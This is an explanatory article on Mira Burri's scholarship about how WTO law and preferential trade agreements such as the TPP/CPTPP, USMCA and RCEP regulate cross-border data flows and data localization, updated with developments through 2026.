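# Mira Burri on data flows in trade agreements and why trade law has adapted poorly

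## How does trade law come to govern data, and what did Burri set out to show?

In *The Governance of Data and Data Flows in Trade Agreements* (2017), the legal scholar Mira Burri asked whether international trade law had responded deliberately to an economy that runs on data, and to the difficulty governments have controlling data to protect interests such as privacy. She concluded that the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements set trade rules for nearly all countries, had largely failed to adapt. Preferential agreements, which are trade treaties between only some countries, had supplied many of the missing rules, above all the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) of 2016. But the resulting rules were fragmented, and they gave powerful states and well-organized industries much of what they wanted.

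Burri, then a senior lecturer at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland, wrote the article for a symposium at the University of California, Davis, in January 2017. The symposium produced twenty-one papers on law and new technology, according to the introduction to the collection, *Future-Proofing Law* (2017). The UC Davis Law Review's programme lists Burri on a panel about the future of the Internet on 28 January. Five days earlier, the White House had withdrawn the United States from the TPP. The treaty was her most advanced example of digital trade rules, and the United States had been its main sponsor.

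Burri has been professor of international economic and internet law at the University of Lucerne since March 2021, according to the university's *Prof. Dr. Mira Burri*. She led Trade Law 4.0, a research project that ran from 2021 to 2026 with 1.6 million euros from the European Research Council. In *EU funding for research in digital trade law*, which announced the grant, the university said the project aimed to understand how digital disruption and trade law affect each other, find better ways to reconcile economic and non-economic goals, and propose a design for trade law that can survive technological change. Burri's 2017 article had left that last task aside as beyond its "humble scope".

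Burri's article is a legal analysis. She read treaty texts and the rulings of WTO adjudicators, and traced which governments and industries had pushed for which clauses. She did not measure the rules' effect on trade, and she conceded that data on their practical impact was still insufficient. In a companion article of the same year, *The Regulation of Data Flows Through Trade Agreements*, she credited preferential agreements with overcoming some of the WTO's problems, but called this kind of rule-making "power-driven" and discussed its many drawbacks at length.

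### Why data became a trade question

Burri and Chander (2023), in *What Are Digital Trade and Digital Trade Law?*, count a Zoom call or a YouTube video as digital trade, along with more obvious cases such as buying a book on Amazon. Nobody seems to sign a contract or pay for the call or the video, but these services depend on collecting data and moving it, often across several borders. A government's legal authority mostly ends at its own border. Sooner or later, a company that wants its data to move freely will come into conflict with a state that wants to control what happens to its citizens' data.

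In the 1980s, before the web existed, the technologies at issue were satellites, computers and software. Large multinational companies feared that governments would stop flows of information in the name of national security or privacy, and some states took up their cause. According to Burri, the United States and Japan tried to write the free flow of information into trade agreements but mostly failed, because their partners were wary of giving up regulatory space, the freedom to make their own laws without breaching a trade commitment. Burri draws on Aaronson's (2015) *Why Trade Agreements are not Setting Information Free* for this history, which also attributes the resistance American negotiators met in the 1980s and 1990s to other nations seeing a threat to their sovereignty.

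Governments did accept non-binding rules. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, issued privacy guidelines that try to balance the free flow of data against national interests in privacy and security. The guidelines have lasted, though the OECD acknowledged in 2013 that circumstances had changed. In the 1980s data mostly travelled from one point to another, between businesses or governments, whereas a company can now process the same data in several places at once and store it anywhere. No treaty contained a broad, binding duty to let data cross borders until the TPP.

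Governments, meanwhile, changed how they control information. Older controls tried to keep unwanted information away from a state's own population. Burri's examples are a French court's 2000 judgment against Yahoo!, which reached beyond France's borders to regulate online content, and Internet censorship by China and many other states. Newer controls keep information from leaving the country. They typically take the form of data localization, a legal requirement to store or process data, or to place servers, inside the country. Burri thought some of the reasons for such laws were arguably legitimate and others less so.

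Trade negotiators took an interest because a localization law affects a foreign cloud company in roughly the way a local-factory requirement would affect a foreign carmaker. The company may still sell in the country, but it must first invest there, and it loses much of the advantage of serving many countries from one place.

Writers disagree about whether to call such a law a trade barrier, and using the term prejudges much of the debate. Burri and Chander class localization among "modern forms of trade barriers". *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), a research paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, instead treats recent trade agreements as obstacles to governments pursuing privacy, national security, taxation of the digital economy and competition in artificial intelligence. Both descriptions can fit a single law. A rule that keeps medical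 records on domestic servers may protect patients and also give business to a local hosting firm. Aaronson notes that many states worried about American dominance of the Internet, and that many of them tightened their restrictions after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. She suspects that the effort to free information through trade deals may unintentionally be making the Internet less free.

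### Three routes from trade law to data

Burri names three ways trade rules matter for data. The rules regulate the goods, services and intellectual property through which data moves, they can require a country to change its domestic law, and, more generally, they limit what regulators may do at home.

The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 is an example of how rules about goods affect data. Its signatories abolished tariffs on products including computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and storage media. By Burri's count, 82 WTO members had joined by 2017, accounting for more than 95 percent of world trade in those products. The agreement contains no rule on data flows, but networks consist of hardware, and she credits it with helping the data economy to emerge. Intellectual property rules also affect data, because much of what travels as data is music, film or software,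 and copyright determines who may copy it.

Burri's example of a treaty clause that changes domestic law is one on intermediary liability, which sets when an Internet provider or platform is legally responsible for what its users do. A country that accepts such a clause may have to rewrite its statutes, even for purely domestic disputes. Burri traces clauses of this kind to concerted industry lobbying, which is part of her case that trade negotiations are a poor place to design Internet policy.

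The limit on regulators is harder to spot because it can apply even where a treaty does not mention data. A parliament drafting a data law in 2026 has to consider commitments its government made in the early 1990s on "data processing services". Burri returned to this problem in a Swiss research project on Big Data. The summary in NFP 75's *Trade agreements* describes it as a dilemma: regulating data across borders challenges state sovereignty and may also obstruct trade and innovation.

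### The WTO duties that a data law can breach

The WTO began work in January 1995 and had 164 members when Burri wrote. Its law rests on three agreements: the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) for goods, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), and a third on intellectual property. Two principles of non-discrimination apply across all three.

Most-favoured-nation treatment forbids a member to treat products or services from one member worse than like products or services from another country. A government that lets Canadian payment firms process card data abroad but refuses Korean firms the same permission would raise an issue under this rule. National treatment forbids a member to treat foreign products or services worse than like domestic ones. A data-storage duty that applies only to foreign streaming services would raise a national treatment issue.

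Much depends on the word "like", which WTO adjudicators apply case by case. They also consider a law's effects as well as its wording. A law that requires every supplier to keep its servers in the country treats all companies equally on paper, but a local firm whose servers are already there pays nothing extra, while a foreign rival has to build or rent them. A complainant could argue that this is discrimination in fact.

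For services, the duties do not all apply automatically. Most-favoured-nation treatment covers every service sector within the GATS, apart from exemptions that members listed when they joined. (These were supposed to last ten years at most. Members have let them run on indefinitely.) National treatment binds a member only in the sectors it has chosen to open, and the same goes for a further duty, market access. In an open sector, market access rules out six kinds of restriction unless the member has reserved them:

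- caps on the number of suppliers
- caps on the value of transactions or assets
- caps on the number of operations or the quantity of output
- caps on the number of employees
- requirements to take a particular legal form
- limits on foreign capital

Each member has a schedule that lists the sectors it opens and the conditions it attaches. The schedule also distinguishes four ways of supplying a service: across the border, to a customer who travels abroad, through a local branch, and by sending staff. A government can withdraw a promise after three years, but may have to make concessions elsewhere in return. The sectors were classified in 1991, so members made their promises using categories that predate nearly all of today's digital services.

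In its 1994 schedule, the European Union opened all the listed computer services, including data processing and databases, with no limits except on the movement of staff. Many other members made nearly as broad commitments, which constrained them little at the time because the industry was young and governments had barely begun to regulate it. Burri imagines the EU adopting a measure that restricts foreign search engines or discriminates against them. Because a search engine can count as a data processing service, the measure might violate commitments the EU made before search was an industry. On her reading, a localization requirement in any sector that a member has opened would also be inconsistent with the GATS. This is a reasonable inference from the texts, but no WTO panel had tested it by 2017.

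The duties matter because members can enforce them. As the system stood in 2017, a government could bring a complaint to a panel and then appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. A member that lost had to withdraw or amend its measure. If it delayed, it could offer compensation, and if that failed, the winner could retaliate by suspending its own trade concessions. Companies depend on their governments to bring these cases because most trading nations, including the United States and the EU, do not let private parties rely on WTO law in domestic courts.

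### The general exceptions

A measure that breaches one of these duties may still be lawful under the general exceptions in Article XX of the GATT or Article XIV of the GATS. These exceptions excuse a measure that serves an accepted public aim and passes set tests, which adjudicators apply in order.

Adjudicators first examine the measure's aim, which must appear on the treaty's list. For services, the list includes public morals, public order, and compliance with laws that protect personal data, and adjudicators have given members wide latitude in choosing what to protect. Then they examine the link between the measure and the aim. For most of the grounds that matter to data, the measure must be "necessary", which the Appellate Body places much nearer to "indispensable" than to "making a contribution". A complainant can defeat the defence by pointing to a less restrictive alternative that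 was reasonably available. A measure that passes both tests must also satisfy the article's opening paragraph, known as the chapeau, which forbids governments from applying the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where like conditions prevail, or that disguises a restriction on trade.

The dispute over the American ban on online gambling shows how a government can meet most of these requirements and still fail the last one. The United States defended the ban as protecting public morals and public order, and the Appellate Body did not apply the necessity test very strictly. The defence failed on the chapeau, because one American statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

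Privacy is the natural defence for data laws, and the GATS names it expressly. Burri suggests that this exception may be easier to use than others because it refers to laws "relating to" privacy, a phrase the Appellate Body has described as more flexible than "necessary". The wording gives her only limited support, because "relating to" in Article XIV describes the privacy laws that a government is enforcing, and the measure it takes to enforce them must still be "necessary to secure compliance". A government that restricts data transfers to protect privacy should therefore expect to face the stricter test.

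## Why did Burri conclude that WTO law had failed to adapt?

Burri gives the WTO considerable credit before concluding that its law failed to adapt. The signatories of the Information Technology Agreement extended their tariff cuts to all WTO members, including non-signatories. In 2015, more than fifty members added 201 product lines to the agreement, covering trade worth over $1.3 trillion a year. In services, she cites a count of seventy-six countries with commitments on data processing.

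Burri also takes seriously the idea that WTO law needed no rewriting, but she objects to it on grounds of legal certainty. The law's non-discrimination duties name no technology, so they can cover services nobody had thought of when governments signed the treaties. Laws made for one technology are also risky, because they are often a response to industries with a lot at stake. But a general principle is of limited use to a company or legislator who cannot tell which commitments apply to a new service.

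### A search engine under a 1991 list

Burri's search-engine example depends on treating search as data processing, a sector that the EU has fully opened. If search counts as an audiovisual service, the EU, like nearly every other WTO member, has made almost no commitments. It could then favour European search companies over foreign ones without breaching national treatment or market access obligations.

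In the 1991 list of sectors, the audiovisual heading covers film and video production and distribution, cinema projection, radio and television, and sound recording. A search engine doesn't closely resemble any of these, and on the wording alone it seems to fit better under data processing. But governments can argue that such digital services are content platforms, and Burri observes that they do so whenever they want to keep their freedom to regulate. She cites a 2003 EU submission as an example.

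The audiovisual commitments are so thin because the EU and the United States never settled how trade law should treat culture. During the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, the EU and especially France wanted to keep culture out of trade law, while the United States wanted to treat films like any other product. Almost no members opened the sector. As a result, a dispute about cinema in the early 1990s affects the law on services that did not exist then. The classification of online games is even less clear. They could fall under computer services, telecommunications, entertainment or audiovisual services, and a member's duties differ under each.

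Trade in goods has a milder version of the same problem. The product list behind the Information Technology Agreement dates from 1989, and a new kind of device does not automatically get tariff-free treatment. In a 1998 dispute over the higher tariffs that the EU charged on multimedia computers and some network equipment, a WTO panel ruled against the EU. The Appellate Body reversed the ruling and left the correct classification open.

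### What two disputes settled

WTO adjudicators had cleared up some of the uncertainty about online services. *US – Gambling*, which the Appellate Body decided in 2005, was the first dispute to concern the GATS alone. Before turning to the exceptions, the adjudicators found that the United States had opened its gambling sector and that its ban on online gambling breached its market access duties. Although the American laws set no numerical limit, the adjudicators treated the ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, which market access rules forbid.

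Burri regards this as a deep intervention in domestic regulation and suggests that it could affect data and privacy standards high enough to hinder trade. It is uncertain whether the ruling extends that far, because a strict standard that some foreign companies can meet is not obviously a quota of zero. The ruling more clearly established that the GATS applies to services delivered over the Internet, and that a government can invoke the exceptions even in a sector it has fully opened.

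In *China – Audiovisual Products* (2009), the United States challenged Chinese restrictions on foreign companies importing and distributing books, films and recordings. China had opened the distribution of sound recordings to foreign companies but denied that this covered electronic distribution. The Appellate Body held that distribution includes online delivery unless a member has specified otherwise. It also made a first distinction between goods and services, based on whether a product is physically tangible. China's public morals defence failed because the United States could point to a less restrictive alternative.

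After these rulings, a government that opened a sector before the Internet must expect that its commitment also covers online supply. WTO law had adapted to that extent without a treaty amendment.

### Why rulings were not enough

Burri asks whether this kind of adaptation is sufficient and answers with a clear "no", partly because case law is patchy. Adjudicators answer only the questions governments bring to them, and no government had asked how to classify search engines or online games. *US – Gambling* may even have prolonged the use of the old categories, because the Appellate Body accepted the 1991 list as an aid to working out what members had promised.

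She also thinks that many of the blocked issues are not really legal problems, because they set trade against culture, privacy or human rights, and the United States and the EU, the two dominant members, disagree about them. A panel can decide whether a privacy measure is "necessary", but governments have to agree among themselves on how much trade they are willing to give up for privacy.

Burri's evidence is the WTO's Work Programme on Electronic Commerce, which members launched in 1998 to examine how their rules applied to digital trade. Almost two decades later, they still had not agreed on classification or a permanent ban on customs duties. She suspected that answering the programme's questions might by then be futile, because the digital economy had changed so much since members wrote them.

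The two problems Burri identified need different solutions. More rulings might fill the gaps in the case law, but they would not produce political agreement. They might even make it harder to reach, because a government that never meant to open a sector to online supply may resent a ruling that it had committed to do so. Some scholars were already asking whether the WTO's adjudicators had engaged in "judicial activism".

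### Rules designed for customs posts

Burri traces the failure further back, to the original aims of the GATT. In 1947, governments wanted to protect imported goods from exorbitant tariffs and from worse treatment than other countries' goods. By that measure the system worked well, with developed countries' average tariffs on industrial products falling from over forty percent to under four percent by 1994. Members later added services and intellectual property. But in her view trade law still rests on the assumptions that products pass through customs and that states make the rules from the top down. Data does not pass through customs, and the companies and people outside government who build and use the Internet have no seat at trade negotiations, which states conduct largely in secret.

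This seems to me to explain only part of the failure.

Preferential agreements come from the same tradition and the same closed negotiations, as Burri points out, yet they produced rules on data flows. The customs-house outlook therefore cannot explain why the WTO has none, though it may explain why rules are lopsided. A better explanation is that the WTO needs consensus among 164 governments, a requirement that smaller groups of countries avoid.

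### Her remedies

Burri proposed a few steps but not a full design. She wanted better evidence on how trade rules work in practice, and closer contact between people who debate trade and those who debate Internet governance. Her most concrete proposal was to put a ban on localization into members' GATS schedules. A government could enter it as a "horizontal" commitment, which applies across the sectors in its schedule, or as an additional commitment under Article XVIII, which covers measures outside the scope of market access and national treatment commitments.

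Burri already read the GATS as forbidding data localization in open sectors, so in those sectors the proposed ban would replace an untested inference with an express promise. Each government could adopt the ban by changing its own schedule, without negotiating a new treaty among all members. In February 2024, a group of members used additional commitments in this way to bring rules on licensing service suppliers into force. But a government that wants to localize data has little reason to volunteer.

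She put more weight on regulatory cooperation, in which governments make their domestic rules work together and oversee the result. She wrote that it might be "the only thing that works" as tensions between data flows and privacy grew. Her example was the EU-US Privacy Shield of 2016, an arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to American companies that accepted certain privacy principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020. Burri also thought it might be time for the EU to be more active in global rule-making, which the United States had led until then.

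### Dispute settlement without an appeal court

In 2017 Burri described effective dispute settlement as arguably the WTO's "unrivalled advantage". But in December 2019 the Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals, because the United States, which accused it of exceeding its mandate, had blocked the appointment of new members. Panels can still hear complaints, but the Appellate Body now has no members, so a government that loses can prevent the panel's ruling from becoming binding by appealing. Some WTO members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them.

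The older rulings remain the best guide to how the GATS applies online. But the United States would be a likely complainant in the search-engine case, and whichever side lost before the panel could leave the case unresolved. Burri (2023), in *A WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, acknowledged that geopolitics had "substantially curtailed" dispute settlement, though she still called it an important path to further legal evolution. Her view is hard to maintain while any losing party can block a ruling. The collapse of dispute settlement removes much of what she had credited to the WTO and makes her warning against relying on adjudicators look stronger.

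### The Agreement on Electronic Commerce

With no political agreement across the whole membership, 71 WTO members agreed at the Buenos Aires ministerial conference in December 2017 to start negotiations on electronic commerce. They aimed for a plurilateral agreement, which binds only the members that join it. By 2023 the talks had 89 participants, accounting for over 90 percent of world trade. Burri welcomed the talks for reinvigorating the WTO's efforts, but repeated that WTO law was still very much in its "pre-Internet state".

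Her account of the proposals shows how far apart the largest participants were on data:

| Participant | Position on data flows and localization |
|---|---|
| United States | Free flow of data and an outright ban on localization |
| European Union | Free flow and a localization ban, with substantial carve-outs to protect privacy as a fundamental right |
| China | No commitment on either; data flows subject to security and to each member's own laws |

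The EU had moved some way towards the American position and had become the more active rule-maker that Burri had hoped for. China wanted to concentrate on goods sold over the Internet and the related payment and logistics services. It said members needed more exploratory discussion before negotiating on data.

Participants made quicker progress on less contentious matters. By December 2021 they had settled eight articles, on subjects such as electronic signatures, spam, paperless trading and consumer protection, but Burri noticed that the consumer protection clauses had become weaker from one draft to the next. The negotiations also supported her complaint about secrecy. She had to work from a leaked text of September 2021 because later drafts were not public. Efforts by New Zealand and Canada to make the process more open had achieved little.

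In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for its own proposals on data flows, localization and source code. The Biden administration said it wanted to leave room for domestic debates about how to regulate them. China's position had already made a common rule unlikely, and Burri had listed data governance among the issues on which agreement was less likely. Her general diagnosis, that political consensus was missing, held up well. But in 2017 she had seen the split between the United States and the EU as the main obstacle, and had not foreseen that the United States would abandon its own position.

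The resulting agreement contains no binding duty to let data cross borders and no ban on localization. In the leaked June 2024 version in Digital Policy Alert's *WTO* (2024), the section on "enabling" electronic commerce runs to about 2,300 words and the one on "openness" to about 800. Some of the duties are weak. An earlier draft in Digital Policy Alert's *WTO* would require each party only to "endeavour" to keep its legal framework for electronic transactions in line with a 1996 United Nations model law. The agreement is closer to what China asked for in 2019 than to what the United States asked for.

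The agreement has 67 participants, about 40 percent of the WTO's members, and its place in the organization is in dispute. Making it part of WTO law means adding it to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty. That requires a consensus of all members, which the participants have not obtained. In 2026 they announced interim arrangements instead, which involve a committee and support from WTO staff, including in disputes. Under these arrangements, the Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, receives ratifications as depositary.

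Several governments objected to the e-commerce deal at a meeting of the WTO's General Council in July, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan reportedly did not object to the substance, but complained that the participants were using WTO institutions without consulting the other members. India asked what institutional basis the arrangements had without consensus, and warned that they could set a precedent. The United States said the deal was not a WTO agreement, and Brazil also questioned its status. Singapore and China defended the arrangements. Okonjo-Iweala argued that international law allowed her to act and that WTO rules did not prevent it, but urged the participants to resolve their position with the other members.

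They had not done so by October. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that at the next General Council meeting the United States argued that the Director-General had no authority to act as depositary, and that the EU disagreed. The United States also repeated that it wants to reform most-favoured-nation treatment, a principle Burri had counted among the WTO's strengths. Meanwhile, participants have continued with domestic approval. Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, notes that Switzerland opened a public consultation on the agreement on 14 October that runs until 28 January 2027.

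### The customs moratorium lapses

In 1998 WTO members agreed to a temporary moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which they then renewed every few years. They never agreed whether it covered only the transmission itself or also the film or software that a customer downloads. India and South Africa were prominent opponents of the moratorium. In 2017 Burri cited the failure to make it permanent as an example of the WTO's paralysis, and in 2023 she called a permanent version the "bare minimum" for advancing electronic commerce.

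The temporary moratorium has since lapsed. The WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended in late March 2026 without a deal to extend it. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) describes the extension as just about the only decision of substance before ministers. The General Council took no decision on it at its meeting on 5 and 6 October, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes the moratorium as "currently lapsed".

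The lapse removes a promise that had kept all members from charging duties on downloads, though it does not itself impose any. A government that wants to charge such duties must now check its other commitments, including any ban in its preferential agreements. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce also bans them, but only for the countries that join.

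## What did the TPP and CPTPP change for data flows and data localization?

The TPP turned a mild promise about data flows into a duty that one government can enforce against another, and it banned many data localization laws. Twelve Pacific Rim countries signed the TPP in February 2016. After the United States withdrew, the other eleven kept both rules word for word in its successor, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). Governments elsewhere have since copied the rules, made them stricter, or loosened them to keep more freedom to restrict data.

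### From "shall endeavor" to "shall allow"

Trade agreements mentioned data flows long before they regulated them. Burri (2021), in *Data Flows and Global Trade Law*, traces the language to a 2000 joint statement on electronic commerce by Jordan and the United States, which referred to a need to continue the free flow of information. The first treaty provision on the subject came in 2006, when Taiwan and Nicaragua listed cross-border information flows among their areas for cooperation.

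The 2007 agreement between the United States and South Korea went slightly further. In Article 15.8, the two governments promised to "endeavor" not to create or keep unnecessary barriers to information crossing the border electronically. This required them only to try, and it still allowed necessary barriers. Burri adds that the electronic commerce chapters of this period were legally weaker than other chapters, which prevailed when the two conflicted.

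The same agreement already had a binding rule on data flows for financial services. An annex required each country to let the other's financial institutions move data across the border for processing in the ordinary course of business. South Korea had required financial companies to keep their data servers in the country, so it had to change its law within two years. So negotiators knew how to write a binding rule on data in 2007, but they did not extend it to business in general.

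Under Article 14.11(2) of the TPP, every member government "shall allow" a "covered person" to send data, personal data included, across borders electronically for its business. Under Article 14.13(2), no government may require a covered person to use or locate computing facilities (servers and storage devices for commercial use) in its territory "as a condition for conducting business in that territory". Governments could take breaches to the treaty's own dispute settlement procedure, as Law360's *TPP holds major potential for digital services and commerce* (2015) pointed out to companies.

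The two articles apply to different kinds of laws. A government that forbids companies to send customer data abroad breaches the duty to allow transfers. If it lets the data leave but requires a copy to stay on a local server, the transfer duty may not protect a foreign company, but the ban on data localization probably does.

In 2017, Burri called these two rules unprecedented. She also cited Todd Allee and Andrew Lugg, who found that only about 26 percent of the electronic commerce chapter's wording overlapped with earlier agreements. This supports her view that the chapter was largely new, but the figure measures shared wording, not legal force. Replacing "shall endeavor" with "shall allow" makes a rule binding but barely changes the overlap, while a long new article on voluntary cooperation can reduce it a lot.

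In later research, Burri found earlier versions of both TPP rules. The 2014 agreement between Mexico and Panama had a binding data-flow clause, although it applied only in accordance with national data protection law. Japan and Mongolia agreed to ban data localization requirements in 2015. The Pacific Alliance of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru adopted detailed versions of both rules the same year, but its negotiators had modelled them on the ongoing TPP talks. The TPP was still the first agreement to bind such a large group of economies to both rules.

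### Who and what the rules cover

A covered person is an investor from another member country, that investor's investment, or a service supplier from a member country, such as a Canadian cloud company with customers in Malaysia. The transfer must also be "for" the conduct of the covered person's business. Burri suggests that "for" may require some causal link between the data flow and the business, though she expects the rule to cover most data that companies send over the Internet.

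Article 14.1 excludes financial institutions and cross-border suppliers of financial services from the definition of "covered person", as US financial regulators had wanted. The localization ban therefore does not apply to banks and insurers at all, so Burri understates the gap when she describes the ban as "somewhat softened" for finance. Banks and insurers have only a separate right to transfer data for processing, set out in an annex to the financial services chapter. Governments can restrict that right to protect privacy and confidential records, or for prudential reasons (to keep the financial system sound).

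The whole chapter also excludes government procurement and any information that a government holds or processes, or that someone else processes on its behalf. These exclusions are in Article 14.2(3), although Burri's footnote cites Article 14.8(3). A health ministry can therefore require its contractor to keep patient files on domestic servers, but a law imposing the same duty on foreign private clinics would need an exception. Public Citizen, an American consumer organization, noted in its *TPP ecommerce chapter analysis* that the exclusions made the chapter narrower than public discussion had suggested.

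Governments could also protect particular laws by listing them in the treaty's annexes as "non-conforming measures", meaning laws that depart from its rules on investment, services or finance. Under Article 14.2(6), the data-flow duty and the localization ban do not apply to the non-conforming parts of those measures (*Hiệp định TPP*, 2015, a copy of the chapter in the Vietnamese legal database Thư Viện Pháp Luật). Two countries with the same treaty text may therefore have rather different obligations. Vietnam also obtained two years' protection from disputes over its existing laws under both rules, and Malaysia obtained the same under the data-flow rule.

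### The public policy exception

A law that falls within either rule may still be lawful. Both articles allow a government to depart from the rule "to achieve a legitimate public policy objective", provided that the measure meets two conditions:

- The government must not apply it in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
- The restriction on data transfers, or on where companies keep their servers, must be no greater than the objective requires.

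If a government forbade clinics to store patient records abroad, protecting patients would plainly be a legitimate aim. The government would still have to show that the ban treats clinics from different countries alike, and that a less restrictive measure, such as compulsory encryption or a right to inspect foreign servers, would not protect patients well enough.

Both conditions resemble the WTO tests, but these two articles do not limit governments to a closed list of aims, as the WTO's general exceptions do. Burri thought the open wording gave governments more freedom to regulate, at the risk of abuse and legal uncertainty. For example, a government could cite industrial policy or "digital sovereignty" and leave a panel to decide whether that aim is legitimate. Article 29.1 also carries over the main WTO exceptions for services, and Article 29.2 allows measures that a government considers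 necessary for its essential security.

### What the remaining countries kept

The eleven remaining countries signed the CPTPP in March 2018, and it took effect on 30 December of that year among the first to ratify it. They suspended 22 provisions of the original treaty, many of them on intellectual property, but Burri found that the electronic commerce chapter survived "in its entirety and without any change". In *From Digital Empires to Common Ground*, Polanco (2026) likewise finds that the chapter largely retains the American imprint.

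In side letters with Vietnam, other members also agreed not to bring disputes over its cybersecurity law under the two data articles for five years after the treaty took effect there on 14 January 2019.

The United Kingdom became the twelfth member of the CPTPP in December 2024. According to VnExpress' *CPTPP sẽ đàm phán kết nạp UAE, Indonesia và Philippines* (2026), the group has nearly 600 million consumers and about 14 percent of world output. In late November 2026 it agreed to open accession talks with the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and the Philippines, and to try to finish its talks with Uruguay soon.

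Costa Rica had seemed certain to join before any of them. Its negotiations were substantially complete by May, according to the *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement Trans Pacific Partnership CPTPP joint ministerial statement* (2026), which Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published in June. President Laura Fernández's government then told the members it would not sign, La Nación reports in *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión*.

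Members have not yet revised the electronic commerce chapter, whose text dates from 2015. The Hinrich Foundation's *Modernizing the CPTPP e-commerce chapter* describes it as "well overdue for an update". In November 2025 officials completed the treaty's first general review. The *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) General Review Report* (2025) recommends negotiations to upgrade the rules on data flows, cybersecurity and consumer protection, and to add provisions on artificial intelligence, digital identities and online safety. Talks on changing the financial services chapter, including on cross-border data flows, could start only if every party consented.

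A year later, members announced that they had agreed to launch the negotiations. Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026) lists electronic commerce and trade in services among the topics, and VnExpress gives mid-2027 as the target for largely finishing the negotiations. Neither report indicates whether members want to tighten or loosen the data rules.

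### How far the rules have spread

Burri predicted in 2017 that other countries would adopt the TPP's digital template. Australia and Singapore had already imitated it in October 2016, when they amended their bilateral agreement, and she later found that Chile and Uruguay had also followed it closely.

To track such borrowing, Burri's group at Lucerne built a dataset called TAPED (Trade Agreement Provisions on Electronic Commerce and Data). Researchers read each preferential agreement, including its annexes and side documents, and code its provisions on digital trade and related subjects such as intellectual property, services and exceptions. As of September 2026, the dataset covers more than 467 agreements concluded since 2000 and codes 130 items, according to Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller's *TAPED*. They publish the codebook with the data so others can check how they classified a clause.

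An earlier version of the dataset covered 347 agreements concluded between 2000 and 2019, of which 184 had provisions on digital trade. Rules on data itself were much rarer. Burri counted 28 general provisions on data flows, 12 of them binding, and 12 provisions on localization, 11 of them binding. Binding rules on data transfers were far more common in chapters on particular industries, with 70 in financial services and 64 in telecommunications. The TPP's data rules were therefore influential before many agreements included such rules. The counts are limited because they give a pact between two small economies the same weight as one among a dozen countries, and they don't measure whether governments comply with what they signed.

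In 2017 Burri also compared the TPP with two other large negotiations, neither of which had settled the question of data. In the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership talks, the EU and the United States had no agreement on data flows. In the talks on a Trade in Services Agreement, the United States, Japan and Canada proposed a rule much like the TPP's. Hong Kong wanted to ensure that free movement did not come at the expense of personal data protection, and Switzerland wanted each country to apply its own rules on transfers. She doubted that either negotiation would outdo the TPP, and both stalled. Governments instead wrote their differences into separate treaties:

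| Agreement | Data transfers | Localization | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP (2018) | Governments must allow them for business | Ban | Legitimate public policy objective, under both rules |
| USMCA (2018) | Governments may not prohibit or restrict them for business | Ban | Legitimate public policy objective, for transfers only |
| RCEP (2020) | Governments may not prevent them for business | Ban | Each government judges for itself what is necessary |
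| EU–UK (2020), EU–New Zealand (2023) | Ban on listed restrictions only | Listed requirements banned | Separate safeguard for data protection laws |
| DEPA (2020) | Same rule as the CPTPP | Same rule as the CPTPP | As in the CPTPP, but without dispute settlement |

The USMCA, the agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada, is the strictest of these. Its localization ban, Article 19.12, is a single sentence with no public policy exception. A government could still invoke the general exceptions in Article 32.1, which are borrowed from the WTO's services agreement, but only for the aims listed there. According to the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), the USMCA's definition of a covered person again leaves out finance. But the financial services chapter has its own localization ban, which applies as long as regulators have immediate access to the data they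 need. The United States thus closed much of the gap it had left in the TPP.

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) joins China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Its two data rules resemble the CPTPP's, but the exceptions give governments more discretion. A government may take any measure that "it considers necessary" for a legitimate public policy objective, and a footnote confirms that the government itself decides what is necessary. It must still avoid arbitrary discrimination and disguised trade restrictions. Other members may not dispute measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, and the whole electronic commerce chapter is outside RCEP's dispute settlement. Given these limits, a company would be unwise to rely on the two rules when deciding where to put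 its data centres.

The EU was late to adopt rules on data flows. In its 2018 agreement with Japan, the two sides promised only to reassess within three years whether they needed a rule on the free flow of data. A protocol added one in July 2024. Recent EU agreements prohibit only the restrictions they list, such as requiring companies to use local computing facilities or keep data in the country, or forbidding them to store it in the partner's territory.

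A separate article protects privacy law. In the EU's agreement with New Zealand, each side may adopt the measures "it deems appropriate" to protect personal data, including rules on transfers abroad. The UK agreement is somewhat tighter, because each side's law must offer companies a generally available way to transfer data. Under both agreements, the EU can keep its own conditions for sending personal data abroad and still challenge a partner that simply orders companies to use local servers.

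Digital economy agreements are treaties devoted to digital trade that add subjects such as digital identities and artificial intelligence. Some change an existing deal, as the *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023) did by replacing the electronic commerce section of the two countries' trade agreement. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, is a separate treaty. Burri counts 10,887 words in it, compared with 3,206 in the USMCA's digital chapter.

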